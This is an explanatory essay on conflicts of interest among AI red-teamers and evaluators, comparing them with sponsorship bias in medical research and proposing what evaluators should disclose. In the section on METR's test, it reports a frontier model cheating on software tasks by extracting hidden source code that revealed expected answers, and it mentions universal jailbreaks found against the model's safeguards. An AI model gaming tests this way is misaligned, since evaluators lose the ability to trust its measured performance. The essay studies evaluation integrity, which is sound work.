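# Conflicts of interest among red-teamers and bias in findings about frontier AI risks

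## Red-teamers, the companies they test, and conflicts of interest

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail or behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A red-teamer might try to coax a model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, or give it a task and see whether it cheats. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it looks for models to test that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide.

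Developers of frontier AI models use red-team results when they decide what to release. Governments and the public also rely on these results, since few of them can test an unreleased model themselves. But many testers depend on the developer for pay, access, future work or goodwill, and others gain attention or donations by warning of danger. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades. Studies funded by a drug's maker favour the drug more often than other studies do, a difference researchers call the sponsorship effect.

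Some people use the term "red-teaming" more broadly than others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it only for stress-testing particular safeguards and treats outside measurement of a model's abilities as separate. AISI uses it for both. Experts there either work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a specific crime, or start from an open-ended goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. The broader sense suits a discussion of conflicts of interest because the same pressures affect both kinds of work. "Evaluator" is the general word for anyone who tests a model or reviews its risks, including red-teamers.

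### One test, from contract to release decision

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, reported in June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI had published sample clauses from such agreements in November 2025. Under these clauses, an unreleased model's outputs and anything the evaluator produces by using the model count as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator who finds something alarming before release therefore needs OpenAI's written permission to tell the public. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and states that this compensation never depends on the results. METR accepts free model access from AI companies but no money.

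OpenAI then gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safety restrictions), and the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR ran Sol on a set of software tasks to measure its "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored cheating. It was about 11.3 hours (plausible range 5 to 40) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when the cheating attempts were excluded. When cheating counted as success, it exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably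 measure. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of the conclusions and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material. In a footnote, METR adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

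OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that four private red-teaming firms also tested the model. They started on 3 June and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack patterns that get past the safeguards on many different requests. AISI looked for them too and found some in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

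OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day METR published. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI limited the launch at the US government's request. It released the model generally in July, after its own Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards and the company judged them sufficient. The system card mentions no outside evaluator with a veto.

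### Who does the testing

Sol's testers already include most of the kinds of evaluator there are. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind; individual cases vary.

| Evaluator | Who controls its access | Who controls its income |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The developer | The developer, through salary and often shares |
| Paid firm or contractor | The developer | The developer, by contract, alongside any other clients |
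| Donor-funded nonprofit | The developer, until release | Donors |
| Government institute | The developer, until release | The government |
| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the developer, with access close to an employee's) | The developer | Usually the evaluator's own employer |
| Uninvited researcher | The developer, which can close an account; nobody, if the model is free to download | A university, a grant, an employer or the researcher's own pocket |

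The middle column hardly changes from row to row. AISI writes that third-party evaluators will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest, which seems too generous. A government institute or a donor-funded nonprofit has solved the income problem, but it still needs the developer's consent to see a model before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is frank about this. METR let each of the four participating companies leave the exercise silently, at any point before that company had approved the use of its non-public information, and it ties that choice to its need for good working relationships. (The report also drew on an embedded red-teaming exercise, which an Anthropic employee had initiated.)

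Red-teamers don't need a company's consent to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of such models from China, DeepSeek and Qwen, that had no company involvement. Researchers who test a closed model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work. The paper's own study of twelve African evaluation projects found that evaluators who had authority over a test's design, but not over the computing, money and model access it ran on, never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the setting differs from that of the large American laboratories, but an evaluator there who designs every question and can lose access to the model at any time is in a similar position.

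Red-teamers who depend on a developer mostly have an incentive to write a mild report. Some other interests favor alarming findings. A security firm may sell more testing if the first round finds problems, a researcher can build a reputation with one striking jailbreak, and a nonprofit's donors may give because they fear a catastrophe. It is hard to say how strong these incentives are, but they still count as conflicts of interest.

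### Conflict of interest, bias and misconduct

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Thompson (1993) distinguishes primary from secondary interests. A primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, typically money. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine changed the wording to "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

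A red-teamer's primary interest is an accurate account of what the model can do and how it fails. Secondary interests include the fee, the next contract, continued access, a possible job and professional reputation. Most of these are legitimate. The National Academies committee explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more.

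On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone, so a person who truthfully says "I would never let that influence me" still has one. Outsiders usually can't establish a person's motives, and often can't check the decision until the damage is done. Checking is even harder in AI testing, because readers of METR's report can't see the raw reasoning behind parts of it.

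Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, rates a conflict as more severe when the secondary interest is large, when the relationship is long and close, and when the professional has wide discretion. Severity also rises with the harm that a bad judgment could do and with the lack of independent review. Red-teamers have wide discretion because their methods are young and much depends on the tester's ingenuity. Their relationships with the companies they test can also be long. OpenAI prefers firms that have worked with it over many launches, for the sensible reason that they know its systems. Thompson accepts that the work sometimes needs an expert who has a conflict, and that the conflict then has to be managed.

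Some hard choices about findings don't involve a conflict of interest. For example, a red-teamer who withholds the details of a bioweapons jailbreak to avoid helping attackers is weighing one duty against another. But if the red-teamer withholds them to keep a client happy, a conflict of interest has influenced the decision.

Bias is a consistent tilt in judgment or results. A conflict of interest may not cause bias, and a tester without a conflict can still be biased, for instance after believing for years that models are safe. Misconduct involves a knowing breach, such as deleting a bad result to please the client. Honest bias covers the wide range of cases between a harmless conflict and misconduct, and psychologists have studied it in some detail.

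Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who read that the firm had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. The cases were invented and the effect was modest, but one line of instructions produced it, even though the auditors had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias". In further experiments, the researchers paid non-professionals to make their private estimates accurate, and the estimates still favoured the client. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased figures.

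Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, describes two standards of evidence. When people welcome a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for support, but when they don't, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason to reject it. A red-teamer reading an ambiguous transcript can do the same, asking whether a worrying answer really has to count as harmful. In bargaining experiments that Dana reviews, both sides predicted that a neutral judge would rule in their favour, even though they were paid for accuracy. Most of this bias disappeared when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the case, so it seems to enter while people weigh the evidence.

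People do not detect bias from a conflict of interest through introspection. In a survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61% said drug promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16% said the same of other physicians. Teaching people about the bias mostly helped them spot it in their opponents.

### Found, framed, escalated

Bias can affect which weaknesses a red-teamer finds, how the report frames them, and whether anyone escalates them.

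What testers find depends on how hard they look. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have honestly reported a result that understated the danger. A report that finds no serious problem may therefore reflect a short search rather than a safe model. A tester with a conflict of interest may stop early without realising why. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people it affects don't know that their behaviour has changed.

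Framing covers scoring, emphasis and wording. For example, METR counted Sol's cheating among the model's "overt undesirable propensities", while OpenAI, summarising METR's report in its system card, suggested that the behaviour may reflect improved instruction following and training for persistence. OpenAI repeated METR's warning that the result was not robust but gave none of the three time-horizon figures. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, but it is also the more comfortable one for the company selling the model. Evaluators also feel pressure to frame findings favourably. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. That rule is reasonable, and it should apply to flattering claims too.

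Escalation means passing a finding to someone with the power to delay, change or stop a release. A tester can report a flaw accurately but leave it in an appendix that no decision-maker reads, or a manager can judge that it isn't worth delaying the launch. AISI's jailbreaks did reach people at OpenAI who could act on them, and those people worked on fixes before general release.

Readers can catch bias more easily at some of these points than at others. Slanted framing is the easiest to catch if the data are public, because anyone can redo the scoring. A finding that was dropped at least leaves messages and drafts inside the company, while a weakness that nobody looked for leaves no record.

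### The statistics of sponsorship

Most measurements of how much conflicts of interest affect findings come from medicine. Suppose a researcher collects 100 drug trials that the manufacturer paid for and 100 that it did not, and finds that 60 of the sponsored trials favour the drug, compared with 40 of the others.

The risk ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5, so favourable results occur one and a half times as often in the sponsored group. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio compares odds, which are favourable results divided by unfavourable ones. The odds here are 60/40 and 40/60, so the odds ratio is 2.25, but this does not mean that favourable results occur more than twice as often. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare. With 6 and 4 favourable trials per hundred, the risk ratio is still 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.53.

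A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the figure. The 95% interval for the risk ratio of 1.5 runs from about 1.12 to 2.00. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. The interval would widen to 0.60 to 3.74 with the same percentages but only 10 trials in each group. That range includes 1, so the smaller comparison could not rule out that sponsorship makes no difference.

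A meta-analysis pools several such comparisons into one estimate and gives more weight to the precise ones. The usual method would give the comparison with 100 trials a side ten times the weight of the one with 10. Pooling narrows the interval, but the interval accounts only for chance. If manufacturers mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, the ratio will exceed 1 even when every investigator is fair.

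## How far sponsorship shifts results in medical research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the usual starting point for measuring the sponsorship effect. This review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, pooled the findings of 75 papers, each of which compared a set of drug or device studies by funder. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a later article on the industry's influence.

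Lundh and colleagues included only papers that compared sponsored studies with other studies in numbers. They searched four databases up to the first half of 2015, in any language, checked reference lists, and asked the papers' authors for unpublished data. The update added 27 papers to the 48 in the previous version. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the protocol for a study of surgical trials, notes that the previous version gave a similar ratio for positive outcomes, 1.32.

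Few of the 75 papers measured everything, so each pooled figure rests on a subset.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results (the product works) | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable harms results (the product is safe) | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
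| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50% of independent studies find that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64% of sponsored studies do (50% × 1.27 = 63.5%). Across the interval, that figure ranges from about 59% to 69%.

The conversion is only reliable when the share of independent studies with favourable results is near half. If 10% of independent studies were favourable, the same ratio would add fewer than three favourable studies per hundred. If 80% were, it would make 102% of sponsored studies favourable, which is impossible. The 1.27 is an average over fields with different starting rates, and it can't hold in all of them. It also compares only how often studies are favourable, not how much better the product looks in sponsored ones. Nineteen papers reported the size of the benefit, but too differently for Lundh and colleagues to pool them.

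The harms figure is much weaker. Lundh and colleagues call the harms results of the two groups "similar", but four papers can't establish that. The interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable safety results a third less often than others, or almost three times as often. They grade this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. (It is also the figure closest to what a red-teamer looks for, so the gap is an awkward one.)

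The 0.83 is the rate at which conclusions matched results in sponsored studies, divided by the rate in independent ones. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. In a typical mismatch, a trial finds no significant advantage for the new drug, but its authors call the drug "equally good". Researchers use the term "spin" for wording that makes results look more favourable, or more alarming, than the data support. The estimate is based on only six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

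### Why quality checks did not explain the gap

Reviewers of medical trials use a standard list of questions to judge the risk of bias. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and whether staff could guess the next assignment and steer a healthier patient towards the new drug. They also ask whether patients and assessors knew which treatment each patient was getting, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure.

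Lundh and colleagues did not find that sponsored trials did worse on this list. If they had, sloppy or manipulated conduct might have explained the trials' more favorable results. Sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment.

Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, think this is to be expected, because companies have more money than universities, hire specialist firms to oversee each trial site, and know that regulators may inspect the work. Lima and colleagues therefore object to reviewers who mark down a trial's conduct just because a company paid for it. But they also describe vested financial and intellectual interests as the largest threat to the trustworthiness of industry-funded studies. These positions are compatible because the list covers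 only part of what can go wrong.

The checks mostly concern whether a trial answers its own question correctly. A company can choose an easy question, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor. It can measure a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, when patients care about heart attacks. It can also use a composite outcome that combines events of very different importance, so that a drug that prevents only minor hospital visits appears to reduce "death or hospital visits". A trial with any of these designs, or with a misleading abstract, can pass every check. Reviewers can't apply the checks to a trial that the company never published.

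Lima and colleagues summarise a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major medical journals. The industry-funded trials were more often blinded and more often had their results posted on a public registry. They were also smaller, and more likely to use a placebo as the comparison, rely on a surrogate as the main outcome, and have positive results.

### Personal payments to investigators

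A company may fund a trial, pay its lead researcher personally, or do both. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and looked for payments from the drug's manufacturer to the first and last authors. They checked the trial papers, the authors' other publications, Google, a public database of payments to American doctors, and patent records.

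Of the 397 investigators, 58% had a financial tie, most often a consulting or advisory fee. The search found 34 people with ties they had not declared in the trial paper, although the journal had given them the opportunity.

The abstract reports that 76% of positive trials had an investigator with a tie, compared with 49% of negative trials. These percentages are easy to misread as success rates, which were 78% for trials with a tie (103 of 132) and 52% for trials without one (33 of 63). The risk ratio is about 1.5. The odds ratio from the same counts is 3.23, which sounds like a much larger effect.

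Industry funding did not account for the difference. After Ahn and colleagues adjusted for it, the odds ratio for personal ties was 3.57 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.7), and it was 3.37 after they also adjusted for sample size, type of comparison, registration and several other features. Among trials without industry funding, the odds ratio was 2.53, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 15, so the sample was too small to show whether personal ties matter in those trials.

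Ahn and colleagues say their design can't establish causation. Companies want to consult the leading expert on a disease, and that expert may run better trials or be invited to join promising ones. *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, adds that earlier research on trial authors' ties had produced conflicting results. It suggests that industry funding probably confounded some of those results, because authors with ties often run industry-funded trials. A representative of the British drug industry's trade body objected, in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry*, that 43% of the investigators worked in the United States and that British trial money goes to institutions rather than individuals. That might make personal ties rarer in Britain, but it doesn't explain why American trials with ties had better results.

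### Reviews with favourable conclusions and ordinary results

A systematic review gathers and summarises the existing studies on a question. Reviewers choose which studies to include, how to combine them and what to conclude, but they don't control how the trials were run. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) found ten studies that compared reviews with and without a financial conflict. These studies covered about 1,000 reviews, nearly all of drugs.

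Hansen and colleagues found that reviews with a conflict of interest reached favourable conclusions almost twice as often as reviews without one (risk ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.11, from seven studies of 411 reviews). If 30% of reviews without a conflict had favourable conclusions, about 59% of those with one would. But they found no difference in how often the statistical results were favourable (risk ratio 0.84, interval 0.62 to 1.14).

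The evidence on results is too thin to show that conflicted reviewers calculate effects honestly but misrepresent them in their conclusions. The 0.84 comes from a single study of 124 reviews, and another comparison of treatment effects, which matched similar reviews, had only 14. Hansen and colleagues leave open whether the more favorable conclusions reflect different results or over-interpretation of the same ones. They also judged eight of the ten studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the two sets of reviews could differ in other ways. But two studies with matched designs found a similar difference in conclusions, which makes that difference more credible.

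The conflicted reviews also tended to have weaker methods. Across eleven aspects of quality, their risk ratios for doing worse ranged from 1.00 to 1.83. Sponsored trials, by contrast, did as well as or better than other trials on the standard checks. A plausible reason is that regulators scrutinise drug trials in a way that nobody scrutinises reviews.

### Milk, juice and soft drinks

In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) looked for the same pattern in 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified each article's conclusions without seeing its authors, journal or funders, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. This prevented the team's suspicions from influencing the classifications.

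Many of the 206 articles declared no funding or had mixed funding, so the main comparison used far fewer. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007), a commentary on the study, reports 24 articles with only industry funding and 52 with no industry funding. Among the studies that gave people a drink and measured the effect, none of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 (37%) without industry funding.

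Lesser and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.61 for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion in sponsored articles compared with independent ones, excluding neutral articles. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest difference to an enormous one. Lesser and colleagues describe the sponsored articles as "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, which treats odds as probabilities. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, repeat the mistake when they cite the study as a warning for AI research. If 60% of the independent articles were favourable, an odds ratio of 7.61 would imply that 92% of the sponsored ones were. That is a large gap, but sponsored articles would be only about 1.5 times as likely to be favourable.

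Lesser and colleagues offer several explanations, including that companies only fund studies they expect to like. Their data support this explanation, since every article with only industry funding concerned either the funder's product or a competitor's. They also answer the common objection that all researchers have biases. Personal biases should roughly cancel out across a field, because one scientist may build a career on a theory and another on debunking it, whereas money from the manufacturer always biases results in the same direction.

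That argument works for rivalries between individuals but is less convincing for whole professions. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that 6 of 8 conclusions by authors who declared a financial interest favoured screening, compared with 10 of 32 by authors who declared that they had none. Profession mattered about as much. Clinicians' conclusions were favourable in 12 of 19 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for authors from public health and epidemiology. The numbers are small, and some authors belonged to both groups, but a shared professional outlook can evidently tilt a literature in one direction too.

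### Studies that found no difference

Several studies have found little or no sponsorship effect. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* covers 356 trials in leading medical journals. The tested treatment was beneficial in 44% of comparisons with some industry funding and 41% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This result doesn't quite contradict the Cochrane review. The counts (65 of 149 comparisons and 108 of 262) give a risk ratio of 1.06, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.34, which includes both 1 and Cochrane's 1.27. The groups were also not very alike, since drugs made up 77% of the treatments in the industry-funded group and 44% in the other. Leading journals may also select trials in a way that evens out the results.

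Studies of surgical trials have found mixed evidence that industry sponsorship is associated with positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies of surgical fields, of which five found a significant association and six did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers 178 trials of hand surgery, also reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. Surgical trials often compare techniques that no company sells, so sponsorship may have less opportunity to affect their results. Counting how many studies found a significant association is also a poor way to combine them, because small studies often miss a real effect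 of ordinary size.

*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that, in the three journals it covers, nutrition studies without funding had more statistically significant main findings than industry-funded studies did. This seems to contradict Lesser and colleagues, but a significant finding is not always favourable to the sponsor. A soft-drink company, for example, would welcome a study that found no significant link between its product and weight gain. When the sponsor hopes for a null result, a comparison that counts significant findings can miss or even reverse the sponsorship effect.

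By contrast, a newer analysis found that industry-sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers say this does not necessarily prove bias. The analysis, described in Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, covered 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Industry funded 68% of them and supplied analysts for 47%.

### Does sponsorship cause the difference?

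Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results and conclusions. They infer an industry bias because standard checks on how the trials were conducted don't explain the gap between sponsored trials and others. Bias that the checks miss could explain that gap, but so could real differences between the products.

The best defense of the companies is that they may choose more promising products to test. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a sensible company drops weak drugs early and pays for big trials only when success looks likely. Public funders have more reason to pay for trials whose outcome is uncertain. If 64% of the products that companies test work, compared with 50% of those that others test, the ratio will be about 1.27 even without bias.

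Companies may also run better trials. Closer supervision can keep patients on the treatment and in the study, which makes a real benefit easier to detect. This explanation seems weaker when it relies on features researchers have measured, such as blinding and sample size. Good blinding should usually make a drug look less effective, because it removes the influence of patients' and doctors' hopes. The smaller samples that Hughes and colleagues found should make significant results less common.

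Industry-funded and independent studies can also reach different results because they address different questions, without either being biased. In 1996 a meta-analysis without industry sponsorship found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial that found the herb did not work for major depression. Critics pointed out that the patients in Pfizer's trial were more seriously ill. Both findings could be correct, but a reader who compared only funders and outcomes would count the pair as evidence of bias.

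#### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested whether sponsorship causes more favorable results by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs. The St John's wort example comes from this study, as does a comparison of two rival antidepressants, Wyeth's Effexor and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so Wyeth's skill at picking good products can't explain the difference.

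Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, in paroxetine trials that the drug's manufacturer sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between those advantages, 14 points.

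Across all the drug pairs, a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is 49% of the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage; the average likelihood was 24%.

Oostrom confirms part of the companies' case. They test more effective drugs than academics and governments do, but they also choose weaker competitors, so a raw comparison of sponsored and other trials mixes these choices with any effect of the money. The effect persisted when Oostrom held the drug and its competitor fixed. It shrank by only 15% in trials conducted after approval, which makes it unlikely that companies were just lucky in their early trials. It was largest, at 83%, when all the trials came from industry and only the identity of the sponsor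 changed. That is hard to explain by better trials, since each company's trials would have to be better in a way that happened to favour its own drug.

Oostrom's result comes mainly from antidepressants, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Doctors score depression on rating scales, which may be easier to influence than a count of deaths. Trials with different sponsors could also have differed in ways Oostrom could not observe, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

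Observable features of trial design explained about 4% of the effect (interval −38% to 45%). Oostrom attributes most of the rest to companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished. If so, sponsorship makes the published evidence look better without necessarily changing any one trial, and an investigator at Wyeth could have run a fair comparison and still contributed to a biased literature.

#### Similar trials across medicine

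Another approach covers more of medicine but matches the trials less closely. Researchers take many meta-analyses, each of which groups trials of a similar treatment for a similar condition, and compare the commercially funded trials in each group with the rest. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets* explains that comparing trials within these groups markedly reduces the risk of mistaking a difference between products for an effect of funding.

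Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the other trials, so a result below 1 means the commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall result was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which was not statistically significant.

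Nejstgaard and colleagues had also planned in advance to separate two kinds of study. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) where the original researchers had asked only whether a company provided funding, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) where they had asked whether the company was in a position to influence the trial. The difference between the two ratios was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This suggests that a company's control over the design, conduct, analysis or reporting of a trial matters more than its money alone, although Nejstgaard and colleagues say the finding needs confirmation.

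*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project with a database of 4,936 trials in 554 meta-analyses. Its preliminary estimate, from the largest of the contributing studies, is that odds ratios in commercially funded trials are 0.90 times those in independent trials (0.84 to 0.96). Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack, and independent trials put a drug's odds ratio at 0.80. The drug would then cut the heart attack rate to 16.7%. Commercially funded trials would put the odds ratio at 0.72 and the rate at 15.3%. The estimated benefit would grow from 3.3 to 4.7 percentage points, which could matter when a health service decides whether the drug is worth its price.

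These effects look smaller than Oostrom's, although the scales differ. One likely reason is that Oostrom recorded which drug each sponsor had an interest in. A database that records only "commercial funding" may include trials paid for by the maker of the comparison drug, and bias in those trials would favor the comparison drug instead.

Chance is not a serious explanation for the overall association between sponsorship and results in medicine, and neither is poor conduct of the kind that standard checks detect. The selection of promising products explains part of the association, but not the differences Oostrom found between trials of the same drugs. The claim that sponsorship shifts results is therefore well supported for antidepressants. The direction of the claimed effect is probably right for medicine as a whole, but nobody can say how much of the 1.27 would disappear if companies and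 independent funders tested the same products against the same competitors.

The data also can't show how much of the effect is deliberate. In a 2002 survey of 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which Ahn and colleagues cite, 15.5% admitted to changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. But bias can occur without pressure. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured the firm even though no real client could pressure them.

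## Listing and disclosing an evaluator's conflicts

Oostrom's comparison depended on knowing which drug each sponsor wanted to succeed. Readers similarly need to know which company funded an evaluator and which finding that company would prefer, but a statement that the evaluator "receives industry funding" omits both.

The table lists interests to ask about when an evaluator tests one developer's model. "Milder" means the interest rewards understating the danger, and "harsher" means it rewards overstating it.

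| Interest | What to write down | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Amount, payer and share of the evaluator's income | Milder |
| Free computing | Market value, and whether it also supports unrelated work | Milder |
| Hope of future access | Whether the evaluator wants to test the next model, and who decides | Milder |
| Equity | Shares or options that the organisation, its staff or their households hold | Milder |
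| Past jobs | Employer, role and leaving date | Usually milder, harsher after a bad parting |
| Prospective jobs | Offers, applications and informal talks | Usually milder |
| Family and social ties | Partners, relatives and close friends at the developer | Milder |
| Donors' holdings | Large donors' stakes in AI companies | Milder towards the companies they own |
| Investment by a rival developer | Size of the stake and any board seat | Harsher |
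| Products the evaluator sells | Anything that sells better if the risk is real | Harsher |
| Fundraising and prior conviction | Appeals that cite the findings; public positions on the risk | Usually harsher |

These are guesses about incentives, and some incentives can work in the opposite direction. A red-teamer who hopes for a job at the developer may want to please it, but safety teams also hire people who find serious flaws. The same interest may also push scores up on one test and down on another, because the developer probably wants a high score in mathematics and a low one in bioweapons.

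Free computing is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. METR uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product of the companies donating them, and estimates that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. The objection has some force, but it doesn't distinguish between two uses. A disclosure should list the tokens METR uses to test the donor's model, which are a cost of the test, separately from those it uses for other research, which save it money.

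Evaluators' rules treat equity more strictly than any other interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges developers a market rate, describes a similar rule in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), under which anyone with a financial interest in the company sits out that evaluation. Developers' internal teams can't meet this standard because shares often make up much of their pay, so an employee who advises delaying a launch may lose money if the company follows that advice.

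Jobs at AI companies are common among the people qualified to do this work. Bosten and Kleinberg examined research on language technology published from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 28% of papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation. By 2024, the share had risen to more than one in three. They counted only affiliations, which a reader can see on a paper's first page, so these figures don't cover consulting fees, shares or job offers.

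A past job can also leave an evaluator with a grudge against the former employer. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 and later worked at METR on a report that covered OpenAI. WIRED reported that Cunningham had complained in a parting message that OpenAI's economic research was drifting into advocacy. A reader who knew only that Cunningham used to work at OpenAI might expect Cunningham to favour the company, and could easily be wrong.

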